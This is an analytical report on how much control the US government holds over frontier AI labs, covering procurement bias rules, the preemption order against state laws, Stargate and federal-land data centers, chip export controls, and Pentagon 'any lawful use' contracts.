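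The export packages come closest to fusing the companies with the government. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, a law firm's summary, explains that groups of companies propose a full set of American AI products, from chips to applications, for sale abroad. The Commerce Department gives selected proposals priority status, and a committee under the secretary of state coordinates federal loans, guarantees and risk insurance for them. The companies get cheaper finance and diplomatic help, and the government gets influence over which American systems other countries adopt. The more a lab relies on this support, the more it has to lose in a dispute with Washington.

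### Conditions on federal purchases

The recommendation on ideological bias took effect fastest. Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on the day the plan came out. He cited an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, and he blamed developers for putting diversity ahead of accuracy. He also wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market, and the order applies only to what agencies buy.

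Agencies may buy only large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

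That exception makes the order milder than its title suggests. A developer can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing its judgments, for example by publishing the system prompt (the standing instructions that steer a model's answers), and may not have to retrain the model.

If a model breaks the contract's terms and the vendor doesn't fix it within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model. There is no fine, and the vendor can still sell the same model to everyone else.

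Even so, this is a federal condition on training, the layer hardest for the government to reach. Labs normally sell much the same model to all customers, so a lab that changed its training to keep federal business could also change what the public gets. The disclosure route and the option of giving agencies their own system prompt make this less likely.

The White House budget office (OMB) had 120 days to turn the order into instructions for agencies and took three weeks longer. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum of December 11, agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

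- its acceptable use policy
- a summary of how the developer built and tested the model
- guidance for users
- a way to report biased answers.

An agency that wants more assurance can also ask about training methods, content filters, bias tests, and changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules. Agencies should avoid demanding model weights where they can. They should also make the disclosure requirements material terms of their contracts, so they have grounds to end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

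OMB exempted national security systems and models under a free open-source license. It still encouraged agencies to apply the rules to national security systems. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* calls the guidance relatively limited because it bans no particular model and mainly requires vendors to explain how they build, train and modify their models.

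Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing rules. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026), which carries out the memorandum, is dated May 8. The Pentagon's guidance came in October, seven months after the deadline. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, the guidance gives contractors 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output and lets officials adapt the model clauses to each purchase.

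The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, had a harder time and took two rounds of public comment on its AI clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to the "unbiased AI principles" and to a possible exclusion of open-source models.

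The companies got much of what they wanted in the clause that GSA issued on September 28, 2026. The new clause, described in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles," along with the ban on partisan judgments. It requires vendors to make only "reasonable efforts" to keep their models accurate and objective. It also caps what a vendor pays for removing a model at 25 percent of the order's value.

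But the agency kept or strengthened its powers over the product. It can run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It can suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor solved the problem. Vendors must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias, weakens safety limits or makes the model perform worse. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that a contractor that builds on another company's model may be responsible for meeting these terms without controlling the model. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, found that some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

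GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its existing rules, and it can rescind that deviation without legislation. The bias rule therefore binds by contract for as long as the administration wants it to. Agencies have mostly been drafting so far, and the threat of termination will have little effect on a lab until it believes an agency would give up a model its staff rely on.

### The order against state laws

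After Biden's reporting requirement ended, the main remaining rules on AI labs were state laws. In the plan, the White House proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules but promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws.

Five months later Trump went further with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He argued that fifty sets of rules burden companies, especially startups, and that some states force developers to distort what their models produce. The laws at stake include Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, the only one Trump named in the order. They also include California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

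A president can't repeal a state law, so the order uses indirect means. The Justice Department had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, for example for interfering with interstate commerce. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The Federal Communications Commission then had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides a state law that makes a model alter truthful answers.

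A state with a law on the Commerce Department's list loses its share of the federal broadband funds that aren't for building networks, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies were to look at whether they could attach a similar condition to their grants. A state that already had such a law could keep the money by promising not to enforce it while the grant lasted.

Trump also told his advisers to draft a national law that would override state ones. The draft could not override state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centers, or rules on a state's own purchases of AI. The order applies these exceptions only to the proposal to Congress, not to lawsuits.

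The Justice Department created the task force, which is separate from its later Super Intelligence Task Force, in January 2026. In March the administration sent Congress a framework for a national standard that would override some state laws but not others, including those on child protection, zoning and public services. Neither step voids a state law by itself, because the task force has to win in court and Congress has to pass the framework.

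The federal government can gain power over the states and still leave AI companies freer. Suppose a state requires a lab to publish a safety plan, and the Justice Department persuades a court to strike the law down. The state can no longer make the lab publish the plan, and no federal official gains any say over it.

If Washington then replaced state laws with a national disclosure standard, the labs would instead answer to one government. Trump wants that standard to be "minimally burdensome", and companies would probably prefer it to differing state laws. But a later Congress or president could make it stricter, and the states could no longer set their own rules. A lab seeking relief would also depend on a single government, which might make it harder to refuse that government's other requests.

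The order is also hard to reconcile with the one on federal purchases. Trump objects when states tell developers what their models may say, yet his agencies require neutrality from the models they buy. The administration can answer that a buyer may set conditions that a regulator may not. That distinction is fair for a small customer, but it weakens as the federal government buys more AI.

### What agencies had carried out by late 2026

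The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the most careful audit, covers all 103 recommendations as of August 27, 2026. It found public evidence of action on 70 of them, or about two-thirds, with seven complete, 54 partly carried out and nine in progress. The public record was not enough to judge the other 33.

"Complete" here means only that an agency produced a public document or program. The audit found far less evidence that agencies had spent money, finished projects or closed deals.

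On the loosening side, the White House asked the public in September 2025 which federal rules held AI back, and agencies began using a faster permit process for data centers. A National Science Foundation program that gives academics access to computing had supported more than 600 research teams. But the government had not created the financial market for computing power that the White House had recommended for startups and universities.

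On the tightening side, CAISI published assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and, with its British counterpart, Kimi K3. The public record doesn't make clear whether agencies use the results in purchasing or regulation. The export program had received 78 applications, but the Commerce Department had not publicly named any winning package, and the Wilson Center found no public financing commitment tied to a package. The Wilson Center also mentions no agreement on priority computing for the Pentagon, though such an agreement might well be secret.

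Agencies moved fastest in buying AI for themselves. GSA set up purchasing tools and negotiated access to commercial models for the whole government. But the Government Accountability Office found that four agencies, including GSA, weren't systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. This is the dependence on suppliers that Nguyen described, and a government that doesn't learn from its contracts will find it harder to negotiate the next ones.

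### Is a list of recommendations weak evidence?

These recommendations may not matter much, because a White House can recommend anything. When the plan came out, Interconnect's *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* described its proposed export controls on the components of chipmaking machines as a serious escalation against China, but noted that they were only a "recommended policy action", not policy. That caution was justified, since a year later the administration had yet to make major revisions to Biden's export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to the Wilson Center.

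The plan was also a poor guide to how the government would treat the most powerful models. On the plan's first anniversary, Whitford and Dress (2026) of the regulatory news service MLex wrote that the White House had departed from it on security and left the market uncertain. In June 2026, for example, the administration temporarily restricted non-Americans' access to Anthropic's newest system after Anthropic's partners reported ways around its safeguards. That is hard to reconcile with the plan's statement that release is up to the developer.

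But the objection is weaker against some parts of the plan. The sentence about biased models became an executive order on the day of publication, then a memorandum, and then terms that vendors have to sign. The mild language about state laws led to a task force with orders to sue. In both cases the president could act through his own departments, and he attached a penalty. Recommendations that depended on Congress, foreign buyers or construction moved more slowly.

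So the orders and contract clauses deserve more weight than the plan. Under them, the government asked little of the labs as a regulator and more as a customer. The plan is still a useful record of what the administration thought it needed in July 2025, because the White House was free to recommend anything and left out training licenses, compulsory tests and government shares in the labs. When the administration later departed from the plan on American models, as it did with Anthropic's system and the supplier rules in NSPM-11, it moved toward more control.

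## Do Stargate and other infrastructure deals put computing power in government hands?

Stargate, the best-known data center project, was already six months old when the White House recommended faster permits and federal land for data centers in July 2025. President Trump announced the $500 billion AI infrastructure program on January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office. Fortune (2025) reported that he appeared with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank, and Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle. Stargate is a private program, although the setting of the announcement made it look like a government one.

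### Who owns and runs Stargate

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* describes a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in infrastructure for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion "immediately". The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. SoftBank took responsibility for finances and OpenAI for operations. The founders wrote that Stargate would help protect the national security of America and its allies, but they gave the government no shares, board seat or reserved computing time.

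Trump's contribution was a promise to act with "unprecedented speed and urgency". The promise came late for the first campus, in Abilene, Texas. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, reports that the developer, Crusoe, applied to Texas for a permit for a 360-megawatt gas plant there five months before the White House event, and that the state approved it in six days.

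In practice Stargate is now a label for a set of separate deals:

- In Abilene, Crusoe developed eight buildings on a campus belonging to a company called Lancium, and Oracle operates them.
- In Shackelford County, Texas, Vantage Data Centers is building a campus that will run on another company's gas engines.
- In New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, an entry in a research institute's database.
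- In Milam County, Texas, and Pike County, Ohio, OpenAI is the tenant of SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary.

So OpenAI often owns neither the building nor the chips. The companies best placed to cut off its computing are its landlords and suppliers.

### How much of the $500 billion is running?

In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank put their plans at nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years. The industry measures data centers by the power they can draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The plans have grown since. Oracle has committed 4.5 gigawatts to OpenAI on top of the 1.2 at Abilene, and OpenAI has leased 1.2 gigawatts in Milam County and about 8 in Ohio. Those four add up to about 14.9 gigawatts.

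Much less than 14.9 gigawatts is running. In March 2026, two of Abilene's eight buildings were operating, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. If the buildings are equal in size, those two account for 0.3 of the site's 1.2 gigawatts. Oracle planned to finish the other six by the middle of the year. Had it kept to that schedule, Abilene would supply about 8 percent of the 14.9 gigawatts.

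The dollar figures are harder to compare, because a lease is a promise to pay over many years, not an investment already made. A 1.8-gigawatt campus in Kentucky gives a rough scale. Its developers expect to spend about $100 billion, including chips, or $56 billion per gigawatt. At that price, all of Abilene would cost about $67 billion, and the full 14.9 gigawatts more than $800 billion. By this estimate, the projects the companies have announced would cost more than the headline $500 billion, which is itself several times the cost of what they had built by the middle of 2026.

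Commercial reasons explain the delays better than any official's decision. Oracle and OpenAI dropped a 600-megawatt expansion at Abilene after financing talks failed. The site would also have waited about a year for power, and by then a better generation of Nvidia chips would be on sale. According to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026), Meta was considering the space and Nvidia was helping the talks along.

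State officials have had more immediate say over these projects than any other public officials. Texas stopped approving gas plants for data centers for two months in the autumn of 2026. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports that on November 19 the state allowed 2,582 megawatts of gas engines at the Shackelford County campus. An earlier permit covered less than half of what the campus needs. Gina Hinojosa, the state's governor-elect, said during her campaign that she would pause all data-center permits until new safeguards were in place. If she does, she will slow OpenAI's supply of computing more than any federal official has.

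### From uranium plant to data center in Ohio

The federal government is most involved in the Ohio campus, where it owns the land. In March 2026, three cabinet secretaries went to Piketon to announce a 10-gigawatt data center on the site of the Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant, as AP's *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants* (2026) reported.

The Department of Energy is leasing land to an affiliate of SB Energy, which will pay to speed up the cleanup of the old plant, according to a department fact sheet (Department of Energy, 2026). SB Energy will also pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission lines, cut its electricity use or supply backup power in emergencies, and spend $40 million on nearby communities. The department did not state the rent or the length of the lease, and it claimed no share of the machines. The campus "could" support research on fusion, quantum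 computing and national security, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), but it is unclear who would have to provide that support.

In August OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 of the 10 gigawatts for 20 years. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centers. The first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028, and construction should run until 2032. Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, found that SB Energy had asked Ohio's environmental agency for permission to fill streams and wetlands on just over 1,000 acres of private land around the federal site. The company had options to buy that land and planned to start building in October. If the first data centers are built there, the Energy Department won't be OpenAI's landlord for them.

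A term sheet dated November 18, 2026, and published in the name of Pike County (2026) proposes to exempt each building from property tax for 15 years in exchange for fixed payments. Annual payments of $5.41 million for each of 17 buildings would come to about $1.38 billion over the 15 years, and early payments of $120 million would bring the total to $1.5 billion. The county was still asking for public comments and had no agreement with SB Energy.

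The US government's largest contribution may be Japanese money. Japan promised to invest up to $550 billion in American projects in return for a 15 percent cap on most tariffs, and the trade magazine POWER notes that the US government selects the projects. The government chose the gas plants for the Ohio campus, which are to receive $33.3 billion of Japanese funding. Under a memorandum the two governments signed in September 2025, the two sides split the cash from each project equally until it reaches an agreed amount, after which the American side gets 90 percent. Neither the Commerce Department nor the developer gave the financing structure when the department announced the Ohio plant in February 2026. If the general terms apply, the US government will have a financial interest in the power station that supplies OpenAI's biggest campus. That would matter more than a land lease, because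 the campus can't run without the electricity.

### Leases of federal land

On January 14, 2025, six days before Trump took office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which tried to use federal land to gain influence over AI labs. It told the Pentagon and the Energy Department to find at least three sites each for frontier data centers. Developers would pay the full cost and bring enough clean power to match what they used. They would also have to meet security standards for model weights and work with the AI Safety Institute to evaluate the models they developed there. Because these evaluations would have been a condition of the lease, they would have given the government more control over labs than the voluntary testing in NSM-25.

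Trump revoked that order on July 23, 2025, in Executive Order 14318, the permitting order released with the Action Plan. The new order speeds up reviews for large projects, such as those adding more than 100 megawatts of demand, and directs agencies to offer suitable land. It sets no conditions on the models.

The Energy Department listed 16 possible sites in April 2025, including Portsmouth. It then chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina to go first, according to *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*. Three sites had a named developer by the summer of 2026.

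| Site | Developer | Planned size | Stage | Who would use the machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy | 10 GW | Lease announced in March 2026; permit filings cover private land nearby | OpenAI, for about 8 GW |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | 1.8 GW | Developer chosen in July 2026; completion due in 2031 | No tenant named; talks under way |
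| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW | Lease talks; no final award | No tenant named |

At Paducah, private investors are to provide all of the more than $100 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Kentucky's utility regulator must still approve the power agreement. A Brookfield spokesperson estimated that construction would take 30 percent of the money and equipment such as servers and chips the rest, according to WTOP's *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant* (2026). So the government provides the land, and private owners will own about $70 billion of equipment on it. The government has even less of an agreement at Savannah River, where choosing Amentum only opened negotiations. MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* lists the permits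 and the safety and security reviews that must follow.

The armed services also rent out land, and the law gives them a stronger position as landlords. The statute on leases of military property (section 2667 of title 10 of the US Code) requires tenants to pay at least fair market value, in cash or in kind. It also lets the service secretary revoke a lease at any time, unless the secretary decides that omitting this clause would help national defense or the public interest. The clause would be a real threat if used against a lab, but the military has the most leverage before construction begins. Banks are unlikely to lend billions for a building whose landlord can end the lease at will, so a developer will ask to have the clause removed before it signs.

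The government also has to find tenants for its land, and they lack power rather than land. *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands*, a study by the policy research institute RAND, examined 12 military sites on offer and 17 Energy Department sites. Nearly all of them lacked the generating capacity for a gigawatt-scale data center. RAND estimated that at that scale the energy infrastructure would cost about as much as the data center. A company that must build its own power station anyway can often build it on private land, as OpenAI's suppliers have done in Texas.

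### The pledge on data-center power

Earlier in March 2026, Trump called the big technology companies to the White House and asked them to supply their own power. The resulting Ratepayer Protection Pledge is meant to keep the cost of data centers off household electricity bills. Amazon, Google and others agreed to negotiate special rates with utilities and state governments, and to pay for the power and the equipment that delivers it, according to MeriTalk's *DOE, Commerce Launch Public-Private Partnership for AI Data Center Energy Buildout*.

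The pledge is voluntary, and the White House asked for it. It can become binding if a utility writes it into a rate agreement or a federal landlord writes it into a lease. RAND recommends that agencies ask bidders for federal land how they will meet it. Even when binding, the pledge only covers who pays for electricity. The commitment in Ohio to use less power in an emergency comes closest to affecting the computing itself, because it could slow OpenAI's work for a few hours or days, but officials would still have no say over what the chips do.

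### The row over a federal backstop

Obligations this large raise the question of who would bear the loss if a lab couldn't pay its rent, and in November 2025 that question became a political dispute. On November 5, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop" could help pay for AI chips. She meant a government guarantee, under which taxpayers would cover lenders if the borrower failed, so companies could borrow more cheaply. Friar withdrew the word "backstop" within hours.

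David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He reasoned that the country had at least five major frontier model companies, and if one failed, others would take its place. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, but said it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. In October, OpenAI had also asked the White House to extend the tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and servers.

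The administration ruled out a rescue for the AI labs, but federal credit was still available for the power plants behind AI. In Executive Order 14318, Trump had already told the Commerce Department to set up financial support for large data-center projects, possibly including loans and loan guarantees. Less than two weeks after Sacks's statement, the Energy Department lent $1 billion to Constellation, a power company, to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft had agreed to buy the reactor's output for 20 years.

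OpenAI got its backstop from Nvidia instead of the government. Nvidia is supporting the credit for the first 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia would pay up to $105 billion if OpenAI abandoned the lease and SB Energy had to sell the site at a loss. Nvidia is also buying $1.5 billion of SB Energy's shares, and OpenAI had already invested $500 million in the company. These companies now have much closer financial ties to one another than to the Treasury.

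The refusal also kept the government out of the labs' boardrooms. In jhallard's scenario, Washington gains board seats by guaranteeing a failing lab's debts. A guarantee in 2025 would have been a first step toward this, taken at the company's own suggestion. But Sacks's argument assumes that a lab can fail without dragging others down, which became harder to believe after Nvidia took on a possible loss of $105 billion for a single tenant.

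### The Genesis Mission and the laboratories' machines

The government also has its own computers, mostly at the Energy Department's national laboratories. Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, to use them for AI in science. The order requires the department to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one platform, and gave it 270 days to show a first working version on at least one scientific problem. In December the department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI.

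The government controls the use of this platform's computers. The department decides who gets access, sets the rules on security and classified data, and agrees on terms with outside partners for inventions and trade secrets. But the frontier models come from companies, which still decide whether to supply them and can take their newest ones elsewhere.

For some of the newest machines, even ownership is less clear. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced two systems with the chipmaker AMD at Oak Ridge, called Lux and Discovery, in a partnership worth $1 billion. It also announced two with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne, near Chicago. Solstice is to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Equinox 10,000. A department official said at the time that under the AMD deal, the department hosts the computers, the companies supply the machines and the capital, and both sides share the computing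 power. This is a fairly pure case of fusion between government and industry, since the laboratory can't run an AMD machine without AMD, and AMD can't remove it from a federal site without the laboratory's consent. Both sides presumably wanted the deal, because the department gets machines faster than through a normal purchase and the companies get space, power and a prestigious customer.

These machines are small compared with the private clusters. The department's three fastest supercomputers in 2025 drew the following power during the standard speed test.

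| System | Operator | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | 30 MW |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 25 MW |
| Aurora | Argonne National Laboratory | 39 MW |
| Abilene, when complete | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1,200 MW |
| Ohio lease, when complete | SB Energy, for OpenAI | about 8,000 MW |

The three federal machines draw a total of 94 megawatts. At its full size of 1,200 megawatts, Abilene is about 13 times as large, and the two buildings running there in March 2026 were already about three times as large. The comparison slightly overstates the private side's lead, because the campus figure includes cooling and the test figures for the federal machines mostly leave it out.

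Comparing chip counts gives a similar result for the newer systems. A Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times as much AI work as an H100, the older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, so Solstice, which uses Blackwells, would equal about 250,000 H100s. Epoch AI projects that OpenAI's New Mexico campus will hold the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s at the end of 2028, about 20 times as many. El Capitan and related systems also spend much of their time on the work the government bought them for, simulating nuclear weapons, climate and materials.

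To train a frontier model without the labs, the government would need computing power on the labs' scale, and it has nothing close. It could rent computers or claim priority under the Defense Production Act, but either way it would be using private machines. Its own computers are large enough to run finished models, test them and adapt them for scientific work.

### Export controls

The government's strongest power over computing is export control, not land or loans. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which chips need a license to leave the country. Anyone who willfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The department uses this power often and doesn't need a request from the industry to do so.

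The rules sort chips by total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Chips that score 4,800 or more need a license for export to China.

In January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration tried to extend this system to the whole world. Its AI diffusion rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips nearly freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained barred. Most other countries were limited to 790 million points of processing performance each through 2027. The H100 and H200 both score 15,832 points, so the limit was roughly 50,000 of either chip per country, with more available under special licenses.

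The same rule covered model weights for the first time. Developers would have needed a license to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, except to allied countries under certain conditions. Published weights were exempt. Had the rule lasted, the Commerce Department would have had some legal control over where OpenAI and Anthropic could keep copies of their best models, and so over release as well as infrastructure.

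On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements took effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. Officials called it burdensome and said it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries. The chip companies had campaigned against it. The general control on model weights lapsed with the rule. When the administration restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest system in June 2026, the restriction was temporary and covered only that model.

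Trump loosened the older controls on chips for China but did not remove them. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licenses for chips that score below 21,000 on processing performance and stay under a limit on memory speed, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The H200 qualifies for consideration, with the government taking a cut of the sales, but the Blackwell B200 scores 36,000 and does not. Sellers must show that American customers will still have enough chips, have the chips for China tested in the United States, and ship China no more than half of what they sell to American customers.

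Export controls affect the labs most when they build abroad. OpenAI and its partners announced a Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, and its chips need American licenses. In November the Commerce Department allowed G42, the Emirati company building the campus, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. The department can approve a project like this in parts and attach security terms to each one. OpenAI can't avoid those terms by switching suppliers, because the controls cover every comparable chip made with American technology.

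That power does not cover chips used inside the United States. Belfield proposes making a lab's access to chips depend on its conduct. Applying this domestically would require Congress to pass a licensing law, or a president willing to stretch the Defense Production Act that far and defend it in court.

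## Have Pentagon contracts given the military control over frontier models?

As a large customer, the federal government can set conditions on the American labs whose models it buys, though it can't ration their chips. The Pentagon has asked for more than any other federal buyer. It began with prototypes in June 2025 and within a year had agreements to run commercial AI on its classified networks.

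| Date | Agreement | Suppliers | Size or scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 16, 2025 | Prototype contract | OpenAI | Ceiling of $200 million; $1,999,998 obligated at signing |
| July 14, 2025 | Prototype contracts | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Ceiling of $200 million each |
| December 9, 2025 | Launch of GenAI.mil, a chatbot site for Pentagon staff | Google | Unclassified work |
| February 2026 | Classified use of Grok | xAI | No published terms |
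| February 27, 2026 | Classified networks | OpenAI | Extra terms on surveillance announced March 2 |
| Late April 2026 | Classified networks | Google | Terms known from press reports |
| May 1, 2026 | Classified networks | SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | "Lawful operational use" |
| August 31, 2026 | GenAI.mil expands | OpenAI and xAI join Google | Unclassified work |

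A contract's ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend under it, and the obligated sum is the money it has legally committed. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon obligated just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing, or about 1 percent of the ceiling. A month later the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO (2025), announced awards to all four labs, apparently counting OpenAI's June contract again. The four ceilings add up to $800 million, but the Pentagon is not required to spend that much.

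The Pentagon disclosed even less about the 2026 agreements. The Department of War's May 1 press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gives no dollar value and no contract language. Oracle joined hours after the other seven companies, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Anthropic was not included because it had refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it.

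### What a lab signs

OpenAI's 2025 contract was an "other transaction agreement", which is exempt from most federal purchasing rules. The two sides can negotiate terms on inventions and data that standard clauses would set in an ordinary contract. If the Pentagon awarded the prototype contract competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can also order the finished product from the same lab without a new competition, which gives that lab an advantage over its rivals.

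The prototype contracts cover much more than software. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily blacked out, that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. All four labs agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where the technology is going, comment on its AI strategy, and forecast the risks of their next models. In return they could receive test data built around military tasks and briefings on missions and threats. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that a company has a conflict of interest when it judges the dangers of what it sells.

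OpenAI is the only lab to have published parts of its classified agreement. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a deployment that runs only in the cloud, never on devices in the field. OpenAI operates a "safety stack" around the model, which includes classifiers, smaller programs that check how people are using it. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman had told staff beforehand that the government would let OpenAI build this itself. OpenAI published no clause on weights, but a cloud-only deployment lets military users work with the model without holding a copy they could run on their own. This presumably explains why the May list includes Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, whose main business with the Pentagon is cloud computing.

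A lab's ability to refuse a use has changed since 2025. TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* reports that OpenAI said its first contract required the Pentagon to follow the company's usage policies, which forbade using its technology to develop weapons. OpenAI gave up that general protection in the 2026 agreement, but it can still block requests through its classifiers and end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

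Control over updates is less settled. OpenAI reserved the right to keep changing its classifiers, but three months later Trump issued NSPM-11, which bars material changes that the government hasn't approved. If OpenAI tightened a filter and a request that used to work failed, OpenAI could cite its contract and the Pentagon could cite the directive. However, the directive binds only the Pentagon until someone amends the contract.

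Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes an ambitious Pentagon guidance supplement from August 2025 on securing the rights to use, maintain, repair and upgrade AI systems throughout their life. Those aims suit software on the Pentagon's own machines better than a rented frontier model, which can't be repaired or upgraded without its weights, its training data and the people who made it. After a cloud contract ends, the Pentagon would presumably keep its data and whatever its staff had produced with the model, and the lab would keep the model.

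### The demand for "any lawful use"

The Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on January 9, set the conditions for the 2026 agreements. In it, Hegseth gave the department's purchasing chief 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The department must also use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". When it buys models, the Pentagon will treat a vendor's ability to deliver its latest ones within 30 days of public release as a primary criterion. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model doesn't do what its users intend.

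Under the new clause, AI has to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general, not a stricter one for machines (Defense One, 2026). The clause therefore rules out only what the law prohibits, and the law places few limits on the two uses that worried Anthropic. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator who wrote to Hegseth in July asking to see the contracts, notes that no statute prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. She adds that the department regularly buys large commercial data sets containing Americans' personal information. A lab that accepts "any lawful use" is therefore accepting uses that many of its own employees would call unacceptable.

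The Pentagon argues that a military supplier can't choose which military work to support. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who is in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The argument has some merit, since a shell maker has no say over where the Army fires its shells. But a model, unlike a shell, is used in making decisions, and its developer often knows better than the buyer where it fails. The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, also calls "all lawful use" highly unusual language for a contract.

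The dispute is about who should set the limits. Congress could, but it had not done so by the end of April, and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) warned that without new laws the contracts could remain open to workarounds. In the meantime, the Pentagon's own lawyers initially decide what is lawful.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

The Pentagon uses the same phrase for all eight suppliers, "lawful operational use", but the terms underneath don't seem to be the same.

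| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the terms | Excerpts that OpenAI published | Press reports, with one clause quoted | The Pentagon's description only |
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" | "Lawful operational use" |
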